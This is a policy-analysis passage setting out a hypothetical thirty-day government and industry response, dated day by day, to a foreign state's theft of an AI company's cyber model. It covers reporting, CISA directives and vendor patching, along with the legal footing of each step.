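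### The first thirty days

Suppose that an AI company discovers on Monday 11 January 2027 that a foreign state copied its best cyber model in December. A fast response might look like this:

| Date | Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company tells the FBI and CISA | Goodwill under the June executive order, though state law may require a report |
| 12 January | It gives the original model to CISA and a small group of defenders | Goodwill and contracts |
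| 13 January | CISA sends agencies an unpublished emergency directive to list their exposed systems, take management pages off the internet and disconnect unsupported devices | Law, for federal civilian agencies |
| 13 January | The military and intelligence agencies do the same on their own systems | Law, but not CISA's powers |
| 14 January | FedRAMP gives cloud providers two days to act and report | Their certification |
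| 15 January | The group starts searching, and owners of private code search their own | Goodwill |
| 19 January | The first confirmed flaws go to vendors and maintainers | Goodwill |
| 20 January | Officials decide which secret government flaws to report | Presidential policy |
| 25 January | Vendors release the first batch of fixes, and the government announces the theft | Goodwill for the fixes |
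| 28 January | Agencies finish installing the most urgent fixes and check for intruders | Law |
| From 25 January | Utilities, hospitals and other companies install the fixes | Goodwill, contracts and some industry rules |
| 8 February | Vendors release the second batch | Goodwill |
| 10 February | CISA reports on agencies' progress, and officials decide whether to continue | CISA's directive for the report |

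Nobody can order vendors or maintainers to take the steps that produce fixes. A vendor can ignore a report it thinks is exaggerated, and a volunteer maintainer can take time off. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) describes a new system, in use since September, that should make it easier for finders, suppliers and CISA to work on a report together, but it doesn't give suppliers more engineers.

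The middle dates are optimistic. Apache took 16 days to release its first fix for one flaw in Log4j, and Red Hat's customers waited 27 days for a kernel fix that was already public. The 25 January batch would therefore be mostly large companies' fixes for their own products. Many open-source fixes would miss the second batch too.

The order of 13 January is the easiest useful step because it doesn't depend on finding any flaws. It would probably leak, since more than a hundred agencies would receive it. CISA could write it so that a leak reveals little, because an order to disconnect old devices and hide management pages would look much like its earlier orders and wouldn't have to mention a model.

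The company's first two steps are the easiest to make more dependable. The executive order already provides for voluntary agreements about new models, with terms on confidentiality and security. In such an agreement, an AI company could also promise to report a theft within a day and to supply the original model to a named group of defenders. A court might enforce that promise too late to matter, but the company's staff would at least know whom to call and what they were allowed to hand over.
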